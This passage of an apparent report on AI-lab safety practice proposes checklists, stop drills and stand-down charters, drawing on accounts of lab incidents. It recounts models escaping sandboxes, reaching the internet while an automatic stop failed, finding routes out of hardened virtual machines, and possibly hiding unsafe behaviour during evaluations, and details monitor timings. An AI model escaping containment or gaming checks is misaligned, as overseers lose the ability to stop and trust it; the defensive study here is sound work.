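| The largest planned RL run | On hold | More evidence of alignment from smaller runs |
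| Many runs involving Astra | On hold | A move to environments that met the new security standard |
| Smaller training runs and evaluations | Under way | None stated |

OpenAI did not give start or end dates for the two weeks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that the company had first told the outlet earlier in August that it was pausing some work.

OpenAI decided on each workload separately, which resembles how Los Alamos restarted its activities. It also moved safety and alignment research to the new environments first, a sensible priority because the Los Alamos shutdown had delayed safety work at another weapons plant. The condition for the largest run was much vaguer, because "more evidence" has no clear meaning unless someone decides beforehand how much is enough.

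### The 30-minute rule

Until August, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on staff use of its frontier models and on frontier RL training, which it considered the riskiest work. It did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. Anthropic had similarly overlooked some evaluations. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all RL training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier model. For Astra, the requirement covers every use with tools.

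The monitoring starts with small detectors that examine the model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or piece of a word). They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's actions, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after this process finds concerning activity.

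If the monitor identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. The teams are "expected to pause the activity" unless they can conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

The most useful part of this rule is its default, which requires staff to stop when they are unsure. The dispatcher at the Cerro Grande fire did the opposite and held back a crew while the situation was unclear. The time limits are less reassuring. Even if everyone meets them, a pause could come an hour after the first sign of trouble, and the long-running model took only about an hour to escape its sandbox.

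OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the inference it monitors. Inference means running a model to produce output rather than adjusting its numbers. If inference accounted for 60 per cent of the computing in a training run, monitoring would add about 12 per cent to the total (0.20 × 0.60). A two-week pause takes up about 3.8 per cent of a year, so a year of monitoring would use as much computing as is lost in about three such pauses. Pauses have other drawbacks, such as a later release, but routine monitoring clearly uses a lot of computing too.

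### The failed stop on 20 September

On 20 September a research model gained limited access to the internet. An alert came within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic stop failed, and the model kept running for about two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

The alert arrived well within OpenAI's 30-minute target, so the monitoring seems to have worked, but the response failed. Under the August rule, staff should have paused the run about 45 minutes after the access began, unless they had shown by then that the alarm was false. The run continued for at least another hour and a half.

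Acknowledging an alert shows only that somebody has seen it. The delay may have happened because staff assumed the automatic stop had worked, which would resemble the primary-backup inversion that Wiener described in airline crews. The Hugging Face incident had already shown why a quick stop matters, but an organisation can have a written stop procedure and software to carry it out without knowing whether the stop works.

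A discussion exercise would probably have missed the fault, because the participants would have had no reason to doubt that an alert stops the run. OpenAI could have tested this by starting a harmless run, sending a false alert through the real system and timing how long the model kept producing output. The test would have exposed a permanent fault in the stop, such as a missing permission, within minutes. Google's live tests found faults of this kind, including an emergency system that depended on equipment the emergency had disabled.

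The same exercise could have tested what people do when the automatic stop fails. The organisers could have disabled it and measured how long the person on duty took to notice, find the manual control and use it. The timing of the drill also matters, because the 20th was a Sunday and a test on a weekday afternoon might have produced a faster response than OpenAI got.

One successful test would not have ruled out an intermittent fault. If the stop failed one time in ten, a single test would miss the problem 90 per cent of the time, and it would take 22 tests for a 90 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure (1 − 0.9^22 ≈ 0.90). That many tests is practical if each one interrupts a small run for a few minutes.

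Rehearsing the stop might have reduced the model's time on the internet from two and a half hours to less than one, but it would not have prevented the model from getting online.

### The September halt

OpenAI halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models from 20 September until 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November. The public heard about the halt more than a week after it began. On 29 September, 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report, reported OpenAI's announcement earlier that day that it had paused training of its newest models.

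In August, OpenAI described new network controls meant to prevent a single breach from giving a model internet access, but it had only begun to introduce them. Either the controls failed on 20 September or they did not yet protect that run. In both cases, some training had restarted before the environment was secure enough.

After the September halt, OpenAI made a more fundamental change to the environment and now trains frontier models with no live internet connection. This is a built-in safeguard, like an interlock in an aircraft. If monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet anyway, the system stops the job automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese summary.

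OpenAI also uses its strongest models to look for ways out of the new environment. *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that these models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines (software that imitates a separate computer), reach the internet by new routes and communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. These findings are good evidence that the search was worthwhile. The post appeared on 23 October, three weeks after the restart, so outsiders could not use it to judge beforehand whether OpenAI was ready to resume.

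### The later halt system

In November OpenAI described Control Room, a new system for stopping models. It connects to every research job in which a model produces output, including training, evaluation and data processing. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. In *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter*, Olivier (2026) linked the system to an alert that had not led to the expected stop.

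The 35 seconds begin when a person or an automated monitor decides to stop the job. On 20 September a person acknowledged the alert about 18 minutes after the access began. If that person had immediately ordered a stop through a working Control Room, the model would have stopped before the 19-minute mark. If the teams had used the full 30 minutes allowed by the August rule, the model would have run for about 45 minutes. The halt would then account for little more than 1 per cent of that time, so any further improvement would have to come from faster detection and decisions.

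OpenAI designed Control Room to survive failures elsewhere in its infrastructure. If Control Room itself crashes, models stop producing output. Researchers would notice this immediately, whereas the pilots of Northwest Flight 255 had no sign that their take-off warning had failed. But this design means a minor software fault could interrupt research across the company, and frustrated staff might look for ways to run jobs outside the system.

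Some faults would still not show up in ordinary work. Control Room could be running normally while one new type of job fails to respond to its commands, and nobody would know until they tried to stop that job. OpenAI says that its models continually test the containment, but a model's attempts to break out of a sandbox do not test whether staff can halt it. It is unclear whether OpenAI also schedules regular tests of its ability to stop jobs.

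### Guidelines for training

On 28 September, while training was still halted, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Aviation and nuclear power companies already use them. OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier RL training. It described full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

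According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a detailed summary in Chinese, the documents should cover three areas:

- **Alignment training.** Staff review the training data and scoring rules, and AI agents look for faulty RL environments and repair them. Staff also track whether a model recognises that it is in a test and changes its behaviour.
- **Containment.** Several layers of security surround the sandbox and the infrastructure that runs it, and testers keep attacking them. The company keeps records of what its agents do in a form that nobody can alter.
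- **Monitoring.** Monitors should catch nearly all known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a fixed time, the affected training should pause automatically.

The last provision applies when nobody is watching, so it would not have helped on 20 September, when a person acknowledged the alert after three minutes. To prevent a run from continuing after somebody has seen the alert, the system would have to stop the run unless a person actively confirmed that the alarm was false. The August rule has the same default but relies on people to stop the run.

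The guidelines also set out who approves a training run. After the training team has written its safety case, another member of staff looks for flaws in the argument, assesses the risk independently and writes a dissent report, to which the team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run.

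A dissent report puts Weick and Sutcliffe's reluctance to simplify into practice. The veto is more limited than a carrier deck crew's authority because only senior people hold it. Engineers who watch a run every day may notice a problem before any vice-president does. The research leaders also have a conflict of interest, because they review training they are responsible for. But they cannot approve a run alone, since the head of safety and the chief scientist each have a veto.

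OpenAI wants to include safety cases and incident response in the performance reviews of the leaders responsible for training. This would give them a reason to take safety seriously, but could also give them a reason to play down incidents. The effect will depend on whether the company judges leaders by how many problems they report or by how well they handle them.

The company should have a plan to pause every run that relied on a safety case if a new weakness undermines that case. Staff should also be able to trace where a misaligned model has produced training data or graded other models, so that they can undo its influence. After a serious incident, researchers should investigate the cause with experiments, and the company should publish its findings and notify affected outsiders as soon as possible.

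OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, and it resumed training three days later. By November it had introduced safety cases and was requiring a review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before release.

### The promise of safety drills

OpenAI committed to drills well before these incidents. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, included "safety drills" to test how well the company's culture would hold up in an emergency, and recommended holding them at least once a year. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* welcomed the drills as one of several improvements to how the company managed risk.

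Version 2 gives drills less prominence, if it keeps them at all. Its governance summary describes a Safety Advisory Group that recommends safeguards, company leaders who accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee that oversees the decisions, but it does not mention drills. The summary alone does not show whether OpenAI dropped the commitment, but holding the company to a yearly exercise would require a clearer promise.

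OpenAI's posts of 20 July and 18 August do not mention emergency drills either, though the August post describes simulated attacks on the research environment. Such attacks can find weak points in the computer systems, but a drill would also involve the people who receive the alert and have to decide what to do. A yearly drill that included a real attempt to stop a run might have found the fault before September, if the automatic stop existed at the time of the drill.

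### Were the pauses improvised?

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) raised the possibility that a temporary pause might not be enough. Dan Shipper, head of the company Every, told Axios that researchers were worried because the problem seemed more widespread and longer-lasting than they had first thought. Steven Adler called for "predictable, verifiable pacing" in response to Anthropic's pauses, but his point applies equally to OpenAI's.

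The charge that OpenAI improvised is partly fair. The Preparedness Framework had set a threshold for extra safeguards before Astra reached it, so the August pause did not depend only on managers' judgement. But OpenAI worked out many of the conditions for restarting after it had stopped training. It wrote new security standards during the August pause and published its guidelines on safety cases near the end of the September pause.

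Outsiders also had little means of checking what OpenAI did, and readers still have to take its word for how much work stopped and whether the repairs were complete on 1 October. Its disclosures did become more precise, since it gave no length for the first halt but exact dates for the third. Its admission that a stop failed for two and a half hours is credible because it embarrasses the company.

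OpenAI's main answer is that a company cannot solve this problem alone. By August the leading AI companies had signed a joint letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Axios called "pacing" the blander term and noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. OpenAI has since called for joint action by AI companies and for government measures that change their incentives and make monitoring easier. It has also promised to argue for compatible international ways of deciding when development should slow or stop, even if this delays more capable models.

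OpenAI, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made a more specific proposal in a post. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate at each of a series of capability thresholds before going further. The first check would assess how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI described its own pause in training and evaluation as a competitive disadvantage, and argued that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals. Shared rules would reduce that disadvantage if every company followed them.

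The proposal would make pauses more predictable, but it leaves open both the exact threshold and how a company would pass the check. To help decide when a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p),

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Companies can calculate this easily, and outsiders could compare the results if everyone used the same text and divided it into tokens in the same way.

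Perplexity mainly tracks progress in pretraining. RL training can make a model much better at using tools and persisting with long tasks without improving its prediction of ordinary text. The long-running model that escaped its sandbox in the first half of the year was dangerous because it was persistent, so the other tests would have to measure persistence.

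## What the cases have in common, and what an AI lab can take from them

The organisations in these cases were dealing with different kinds of failure, and the evidence that their routines worked varies widely.

| Case | Failure addressed | How often the task repeats | How soon errors show | Who can stop work | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cockpit checklists | Forgotten or wrong settings | Several times a day | Within minutes, but most skipped checks do no harm | The pilots | Good on how lists fail, weak on how many accidents they prevent |
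| Surgical checklist | Missed steps, poor communication | Every operation | Minutes to weeks | Anyone in principle, but junior staff may not dare | Mixed |
| Catheter programme | Infections | Every insertion | Days | Any member of staff, in Michigan | Fairly good for the programme, unknown for the list alone |
| Maternity drills | Slow or wrong response | Rarely for any one midwife | Minutes | Nobody, because a birth cannot wait | Mixed |
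| Google's live tests | Hidden faults in backups and procedures | Main test once a year | During the test | A command centre | Strong for finding faults, unknown for preventing outages |
| Navy stand-downs | No single failure | Flying is daily | Seconds to months | Senior commanders, or any sailor on a carrier's deck | Very weak |
| Los Alamos shutdown | Ignored rules, unreliable records | Varied across 384 activities | At once for an injury, much later for a false record | The director | Strong for finding faults, weak for changing behaviour |
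| Anthropic's April freeze | Faulty training environments | Throughout training | Weeks or months, if ever | Not public | Company figures on faults found, little on later harm |
| OpenAI's September halt | Internet access and a failed stop | Every run with tools | Minutes, with a working monitor | Staff on call and senior leaders | One incident, in the company's own account |

The evidence that these routines find faults is much stronger than the evidence that they make people behave more safely. Google, Los Alamos and Anthropic all found serious problems when they stopped or deliberately broke something. Attempts to make staff more careful gave less consistent results, even in randomised trials. An AI lab should therefore start with routines that test its equipment and procedures.

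Routines decay more easily when errors take a long time to show, as happened with the Bedford crew's flight-control checks. A faulty training environment can likewise reward cheating for months before anyone notices. Labs can get faster feedback by planting harmless faults and seeing whether their checks catch them.

People close to the work are well placed to call short halts, because they often see trouble first and can stop a task with little disruption. Halting a whole organisation needs a senior decision, because somebody has to weigh the effects on other work. No study in the table tested this division of authority by itself, so the case for it rests on experience and common sense.

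### Proposals to apply high-reliability ideas to AI

For several years, researchers have suggested borrowing from high-reliability organisations. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) combines high-reliability research with normal accident theory and describes "practical drift", a term from earlier accident research for staff gradually replacing the written procedure with easier ways of working. Drift may do little harm on an ordinary day, but in an emergency several teams have to act together, and each may expect the others to follow a procedure that nobody uses any more. A drill can reveal the drift while there is still time to correct the procedure or the habit.

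*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers of high-risk AI should have to show regulators that their risks are acceptably low. Part of the evidence would come from safety-culture assessments like those at nuclear plants, where international experts watch the work, interview staff and examine past decisions. Developers would also need emergency plans that involve government officials. Visiting experts could notice gaps between written and actual practice that a questionnaire would miss. However, the mixed results from children's hospitals suggest that a good safety-culture score may not mean less harm.

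Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) make the most recent and most sceptical of these proposals in *Unsafe at any AUC*. They warn that managers cannot install a safety culture as if it were software. They recommend incident exercises and "premortems", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works out why. They also argue that permission to raise a concern achieves little unless the organisation has agreed beforehand that certain concerns will be decisive. OpenAI's rule that staff should pause a run when in doubt is an agreement of this kind.

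All three papers argue from other industries. None tests a routine inside an AI lab.

### How AI labs differ

An AI lab's tasks and tools can change every month, while an airliner's controls stay much the same for years. A sandbox that contained one model may not contain the next, as OpenAI found when a more persistent model kept looking for a way out. A lab therefore has to review its checklists far more often than an airline does, and give each safety approval an expiry date.

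AI agents also do much of a lab's work. OpenAI expects models to drive most of its security work soon, including defence against other models. An agent can inspect thousands of environments without the lapses that boredom causes in people. But two copies of one model may miss the same problems, so one copy checking the other is less independent than a second pilot. Ordinary software is better for checking simple facts, such as whether a network connection is open. People or a different model can then check the judgements.

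Unlike a wing flap, a model may behave differently during a check. Navaie (2026) points out in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that an advanced model may hide unsafe behaviour in an evaluation, so a pass can be misleading. Tests can also miss a problem. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment as severe as its models showed in the cybersecurity incidents. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution. Where possible, a lab should rely on checks whose results the model cannot influence, such as testing whether a stop command cuts off the model's output, which should not depend on the model's cooperation.

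Finally, when an AI company halts work, its rivals gain. Navaie treats the adoption of strict research standards as a coordination problem, because whoever adopts them first takes on a disadvantage that others avoid. This competitive pressure is a serious obstacle to long stand-downs, but a much weaker excuse for skipping a ten-minute check.

### Would checklists become an empty ritual?

Some people in AI safety doubt that these routines will transfer to AI labs. They argue that checklists suit aviation and parts of medicine because people understand the work well enough to write down the right steps. AI research is much less settled, and its mistakes may take longer to appear. Staff might therefore fill in forms that don't fit the work, learn to ignore them, and become more comfortable with breaking rules, which could leave the lab less safe than if it had never adopted the checklist.

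Checklists can become empty paperwork even when the work is well understood. Ontario's hospitals reported near-perfect use of the surgical checklist without a clear fall in complications, and English doctors sometimes filled in the catheter form after the procedure. Research with no agreed steps probably carries the same risk. Kroll and colleagues warn that documents about AI systems can become "expensive but meaningless rituals", a phrase they take from research on auditing.

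However, some of a lab's work is routine rather than open-ended research. Staff repeatedly launch training runs, open sandboxes, give models access to tools and release new versions. Evaluations are routine too, and somebody could have found the fault behind Anthropic's July incidents by trying to connect to the internet, without a theory of how the model thinks.

A checklist is much less useful for deciding which experiment to try or whether a strange result indicates a dangerous goal. A yes-or-no item such as "the model is aligned" would give false reassurance, because nobody knows how to establish that reliably. Structural engineering offers a better precedent for these questions. *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) reports that structural engineers use checklists to make sure the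 right people have met and discussed risks that may not be known in advance. It also notes that there is little research on whether these lists work.

The objection is therefore a good reason to keep checklists short and limit them to repeated steps, but it does not justify launching a run without checking the network. Even repeated steps change as models improve, so a list that nobody revises will eventually become the ritual that critics fear.

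### A checklist before a training run

The example below is for an RL run in which a capable model can use tools. Software should block the launch until the first five items pass, and staff should confirm the rest.

| Item | Evidence | Who or what enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The run cannot reach anything outside its permitted network | Results of attempted connections from inside the sandbox | Software |
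| 2. The stop works | Time taken to halt a small copy of the job | Software |
| 3. The monitor is on and its alerts reach somebody | A test alert that the person on duty has answered | Software |
| 4. Every environment has a current certificate | Date and version of each certificate | Software |
| 5. The reward does not depend on the model's chain of thought | A scan of everything the scoring system receives, and a person's reading of 100 random samples | Software, with a person |
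| 6. The tasks are possible and the instructions state the limits | A worked solution for each type of task, and the exact instructions | A person |
| 7. Somebody on every shift can stop the run | Names, hours and date of each person's last drill | A person |
| 8. The team has discussed what is new | A written note of what differs from the last run and what would make the team stop | The whole team |

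The checklist puts the most dangerous faults first, as Degani and Wiener advised for pilots. Someone from outside the team should read each of the last three items aloud, and a team member should answer with the evidence. The whole checklist should expire after 24 hours, or as soon as anyone changes the run's settings, so that nobody relies on old answers as the burn boss did at Cerro Grande.

Item 5 addresses the accidental training that led to Anthropic's April freeze. The Alignment Forum post *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* (chain of thought) speculates that many groups were building environments and nobody was responsible for preventing this mistake in all of them. It estimates that reading 100 random samples of the scoring system's input would probably have caught the error.

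That depends on how common the error was. If it affected a share p of the samples, the chance of finding at least one example would be

1 − (1 − p)^100.

Someone who reads 100 random samples has about a 95 per cent chance of seeing an error that affects 3 per cent of samples, but only a 39 per cent chance if it affects 0.5 per cent. The reader could therefore easily miss a fault confined to one small environment. Software should scan all the inputs, while the person looks for problems the scan was not written to find. Staff should also read some samples from every new environment.

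Software that blocks a launch can fail too, as the Gulfstream interlock did when it let the throttles move too far. Once a month, someone should submit a harmless run with a deliberate fault, such as an expired certificate, and confirm that the system rejects it. Anthropic was already building a similar safeguard in August, to stop employees from accidentally running AI agents with weaker protections than its other work has.

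Opening a sandbox for an evaluation would need only items 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7. A release needs a different list. For example, staff would confirm that the release version is the one they tested, that its safeguards are on, and that they can withdraw it.

### A drill that stops a real job

In this drill, the organisers put a false alarm into the monitoring system of a real job, and the person on duty, who does not know it is false, has to stop the job. The alarm describes a model reaching the internet, and the lab's rule for such alarms is to stop the job first and investigate afterwards.

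| Target time after the alert | Action | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | Send the false alert by the same route as a real one | Drill leader |
| 3 minutes | Acknowledge the alert | Person on duty |
| 5 minutes | Order the stop | Person on duty |
| 6 minutes | Cut off the model's output | Automatic stop |
| 10 minutes | Confirm from the machines themselves that the job has stopped | Infrastructure engineer |
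| 15 minutes | If it has not, finish stopping it with a separate manual control | Infrastructure engineer |
| 60 minutes | Restart from the last saved copy | Owner of the job |

These targets are suggestions, but the early ones seem realistic given OpenAI's quick acknowledgement of the September alert and its later halt system. The engineer's confirmation matters because a control panel may show that a job has stopped when it is still running.

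A safety observer watches the whole drill and can cancel it. The observer also makes sure that a second person is available to handle real alerts, and everyone knows a phrase that means a real emergency has begun. The organisers should choose a job that saves its progress often and does not serve customers. In some drills, they should disable the automatic stop to test the manual one, but only on a harmless job with no dangerous tools.

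Drills should happen about once a month, at unannounced times that include nights and weekends. Over a year they should cover every type of job, because a stop that works for training may fail for an evaluation. If a job saves its progress every 30 minutes, a stop will lose 15 minutes of work on average. Another 55 minutes pass between the stop order and the restart, so each drill would delay that job by about 70 minutes. Twelve drills would lose 14 job-hours a year, whereas a two-week pause loses 336 hours for every job it affects.

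False alarms could teach staff to take alerts less seriously, as may have happened with Anthropic's reviewers. One drill a month should add little to this problem if the ordinary monitor is reasonably precise. Staff must stop the job even if they suspect a drill. The lab should also keep drill records out of its training data, or future models might learn to recognise drills.

The drill leader then lists every fault, gives each one an owner and a deadline, and repeats the failed part once it is fixed. Nobody should be criticised for stopping a job that turned out to be safe.

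### A stand-down charter

A charter settles the rules for a stand-down before anyone is under pressure. A short one might read as follows:

1. **Triggers.** A stand-down begins when a model reaches a system outside its limits, when a stop fails, or when staff discover that a required monitor was not running. Anyone may also call one over another serious danger.
2. **Who may call it.** Anyone working on a run, including a contractor, may stop that run without permission. The head of safety or the head of research, acting alone, may stop a group of runs or all of them.
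3. **Scope.** The halt covers every job that relies on the part that failed. A job may leave the halt early if its owner shows that it does not rely on that part. If nobody knows which part failed, all runs with tools stop.
4. **Work that continues.** Staff keep monitoring models already in use, investigating the incident and repairing security faults. Other safety research moves first to any environment that meets the new standard. Exempt work has a named supervisor and a live monitor.
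5. **Exit criteria.** Within 48 hours, the head of safety publishes the criteria to all staff. Each criterion has a test and a pass mark. After a failed stop, for example, staff must find the cause and then complete 60 test stops in a row without a failure.
6. **Restart.** For low-risk work, the team's manager and a safety reviewer from outside the team sign. For high-risk work, the heads of safety and research both sign. Whoever called the halt may write an objection, which the signatories must answer.
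7. **Overrides and records.** The chief executive may override the charter only by giving written reasons to the board on the same day. Staff record time lost from the first day, and the company later publishes the dates, scope, exit criteria and serious faults found.

Each trigger is a specific failure. A trigger such as "an unusually bad month" would make it easy to mistake regression to the mean for success. A specific failure also gives investigators a place to start, which the Navy's one-day halts did not.

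Passing all 60 test stops would be good evidence that the stop fails less than about one time in 20, but not that it fails less than one time in 1,000. A stop that failed one time in 20 would still pass all 60 tests about 5 per cent of the time (0.95^60 ≈ 0.046). The tests also have to resemble a real emergency, including a busy system and a tired person on duty.

The override rule borrows from site reliability engineering, the discipline that large technology companies use to keep their services running. Engineers often use an "error budget", the amount of failure they will tolerate. A service that promises to be up 99.9 per cent of the time can be down for about 43 minutes in 30 days. Once it has used up that time, the company may delay new features until the service is more reliable. Kroll and colleagues explain that leaders can often override the budget, but that doing so is deliberately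 burdensome and requires a review afterwards. They argue that the method works because leaders commit to it in advance.

A company usually benefits from reliability, because customers leave when a service keeps failing, but it may not benefit from a long halt to training. A chief executive under pressure from rivals could give the board a reason and continue training, so a charter is stronger if an outside evaluator repeats some of the exit tests. Independent checks are still uncommon in AI safety research. In a pilot review of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent check of its main claim.

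### What practitioners wanted from a checklist

Madaio, Stark and colleagues' 2020 study is an early look at how people in AI companies might adopt a checklist for fairness problems, such as a product working worse for some groups of people. The researchers interviewed practitioners from 12 technology companies, drafted a checklist and revised it with them in workshops. The first draft covered six stages of a product's life, with six to fourteen items for each.

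Work on fairness mostly depended on a few committed people. They had no official point at which to raise a problem, and some feared that slowing a product would harm their careers. One described having to be an "annoying squeaky wheel". Several compared a checklist to the "big red button" in software security, and one asked how a company could give everyone such a button without labelling the people who pressed it as troublemakers.

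Participants mostly liked the idea of a checklist, but wanted it to fit their existing work. Most could name points when their team already paused and could go through the items. They also wanted examples, guidance and support from senior managers. Some worried that colleagues would complete the list superficially, or that any numerical target would be easy to game. Many of the final items therefore set no pass mark and ask teams to examine and discuss a problem.

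The study shows what practitioners thought would help, but it did not measure whether they later used the list or whether their products became fairer. The warning about numerical targets applies less to the software-enforced items above, because a test can establish that a sandbox connection is closed but cannot settle fairness in the same way. In *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues later examined how practitioners adapt a general fairness checklist to their own work, since general advice can be too vague to use. An AI lab could let teams add items in the same way, but the Scottish maternity units show the danger of letting them remove important ones.

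Newer work, such as Kroll and colleagues' review, covers safety culture in more depth but still draws mainly on disasters and other industries. No published field study appears to have measured the effect of a safety routine inside a leading AI lab.

### Keeping the routines in use

People will seldom stop work if they expect to be punished for it later. The lab should keep mistaken stops out of performance reviews and publicly thank people who act on reasonable evidence, as carrier officers did. One participant in the 2020 study said that accessibility checks made it clear when a product had to wait, even if few people had asked. Teams at that participant's organisation had once released products with accessibility problems, but later held them back.

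Official critics need similar protection. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which assigning someone to play devil's advocate had limited effect when the disagreement was not genuine. A critic also needs independence, information and some influence over the decision. In OpenAI's dissent reports, a reviewer whose job is to disagree may produce objections that everyone treats as a formality. Choosing a reviewer who already has doubts might help.

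The routines also have to leave time for other work. If a lab launches 50 large runs a week and two people spend ten minutes on each checklist, the checklists take almost 17 hours of staff time a week. If software handles most of the items and their conversation takes four minutes, the total falls below seven hours. Small experiments with no tools could skip the checklist.

Checklists tend to grow after every incident, so each item should have an owner and a review date six months ahead. The owner has to explain which failure the item prevents and whether software could now prevent it instead. When somebody proposes a ninth item, the team should remove, merge or automate an existing one.

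A checklist item that has never found a fault may still be useful. The fault may be rare, or people may be answering without looking. Planting a harmless fault can show which is happening. If staff catch it, the item's owner can weigh the effort of the check against the danger of the fault. If they miss it, the team needs a better check, and deleting the item would only hide the problem.

### Legal duties on incident response

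California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. They must report such an incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law's definition of a critical safety incident would exclude many near misses because it mostly covers actual harm, though it also includes cases where a model deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that substantially raises the risk of catastrophe.

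The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to do so. But it does not clearly give an engineer the right to stop a run, so a company would have to grant that authority itself.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), large developers will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which makes reporting of serious incidents compulsory for the most powerful models. The code's deadlines for a first report depend on the harm:

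| Type of incident | Deadline after the company becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

None of the three appears to require emergency drills. A company could have a written response plan and report every incident on time without ever having tested whether it can stop a model. The deadlines also give companies days to report, while a model can do damage within minutes.

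Companies may apply their legal frameworks more narrowly than their own safety rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's duties under the California and EU laws, applies its risk processes to released models. It covers internal use only in some cases, for risks that involve bypassing oversight. The failed stop in September involved a research model, so a drill requirement limited to released products could have missed the system that most needed testing.

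## Testing whether a routine works

A lab that is at all careful has so few serious incidents that chance will usually hide the effect of a new checklist or drill. This makes the most natural test, counting serious incidents before and after the lab adopts the routine, unreliable.

### Why serious incidents are too rare

Suppose that a lab has an average of four serious incidents a year, and a new routine cuts the average to two. If incidents happen independently of each other, the lab will have fewer incidents in the first year with the routine than in the year before about 73 per cent of the time. If the routine does nothing, the count will still fall about 43 per cent of the time. A fall in the first year is therefore weak evidence that the routine works, and a routine that halves the average number of incidents will seem useless or harmful more than a quarter of the time.

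A longer comparison is more reliable. Researchers usually accept a 5 per cent chance of announcing a difference when there is none, and want at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one, which they call 80 per cent power. If the yearly average falls from a to b, the number of years they need in each period is roughly

T = (1.96 + 0.84)² / (2 × (√a − √b)²).

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. The formula uses square roots because the square root of a random count varies by about the same amount whatever its average. For a fall from four to two,

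T = 7.84 / (2 × (2 − 1.414)²) ≈ 11.4.

To detect a halving of serious incidents, the lab would need about eleven years of records from before the routine began and eleven from after. By then it would have replaced its models, its tools and most of its staff, so nobody could tell which change had reduced the incidents. Even if the routine prevented nine incidents in ten, detecting the effect would take about two years of records before and two after. Ten similar labs that pooled their records could detect a halving with a little over a year before and after, but they would have to agree on what counts as serious and report it honestly.

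### Counting faults instead

Faults are much more common than disasters, so a process measure can give an answer sooner. Suppose that inspectors find faults in 10 per cent of RL environments, close to the share that Anthropic flagged in April, and a new approval checklist cuts this to 5 per cent. The number of inspections needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

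where p₁ and p₂ are the two fault rates. Here that gives

n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.0475) / 0.05² ≈ 430.

A large lab could do this in weeks. The inspectors should choose environments at random and not know which ones went through the checklist. If they miss a fifth of the faults in both groups, a true fall from 10 to 5 per cent will appear as a fall from 8 to 4 per cent, and they will need about 550 inspections per group.

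The formula also assumes that each inspection is a separate piece of evidence, which is often untrue in an AI lab. Environments and training runs that share code can all fail for the same reason, as happened when faults in Anthropic's shared software caused accidental training on the model's reasoning. To allow for this, analysts multiply the sample by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of inspected environments that share code, and ρ measures how strongly faults cluster, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (either all of them have the fault or none does). With 20 environments to each body of code and a ρ of only 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9 and the lab needs about 1,250 inspections per group. If ρ is 1, inspecting all 20 tells the lab no more than inspecting one.

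A routine that reduces faults may not reduce harm. In the BetterBirth trial, coached staff followed far more of the recommended steps, but births became no safer. A lab should therefore measure faults that it has separate reasons to think are dangerous. Training environments that reward cheating are one example, because Anthropic trained a model on 80 of them and it behaved dangerously in simulations.

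### How many successful stops are enough

A lab that has stopped 30 test jobs without a failure may feel confident in its stop. If the stop really fails with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that is still reasonably consistent with the record is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.

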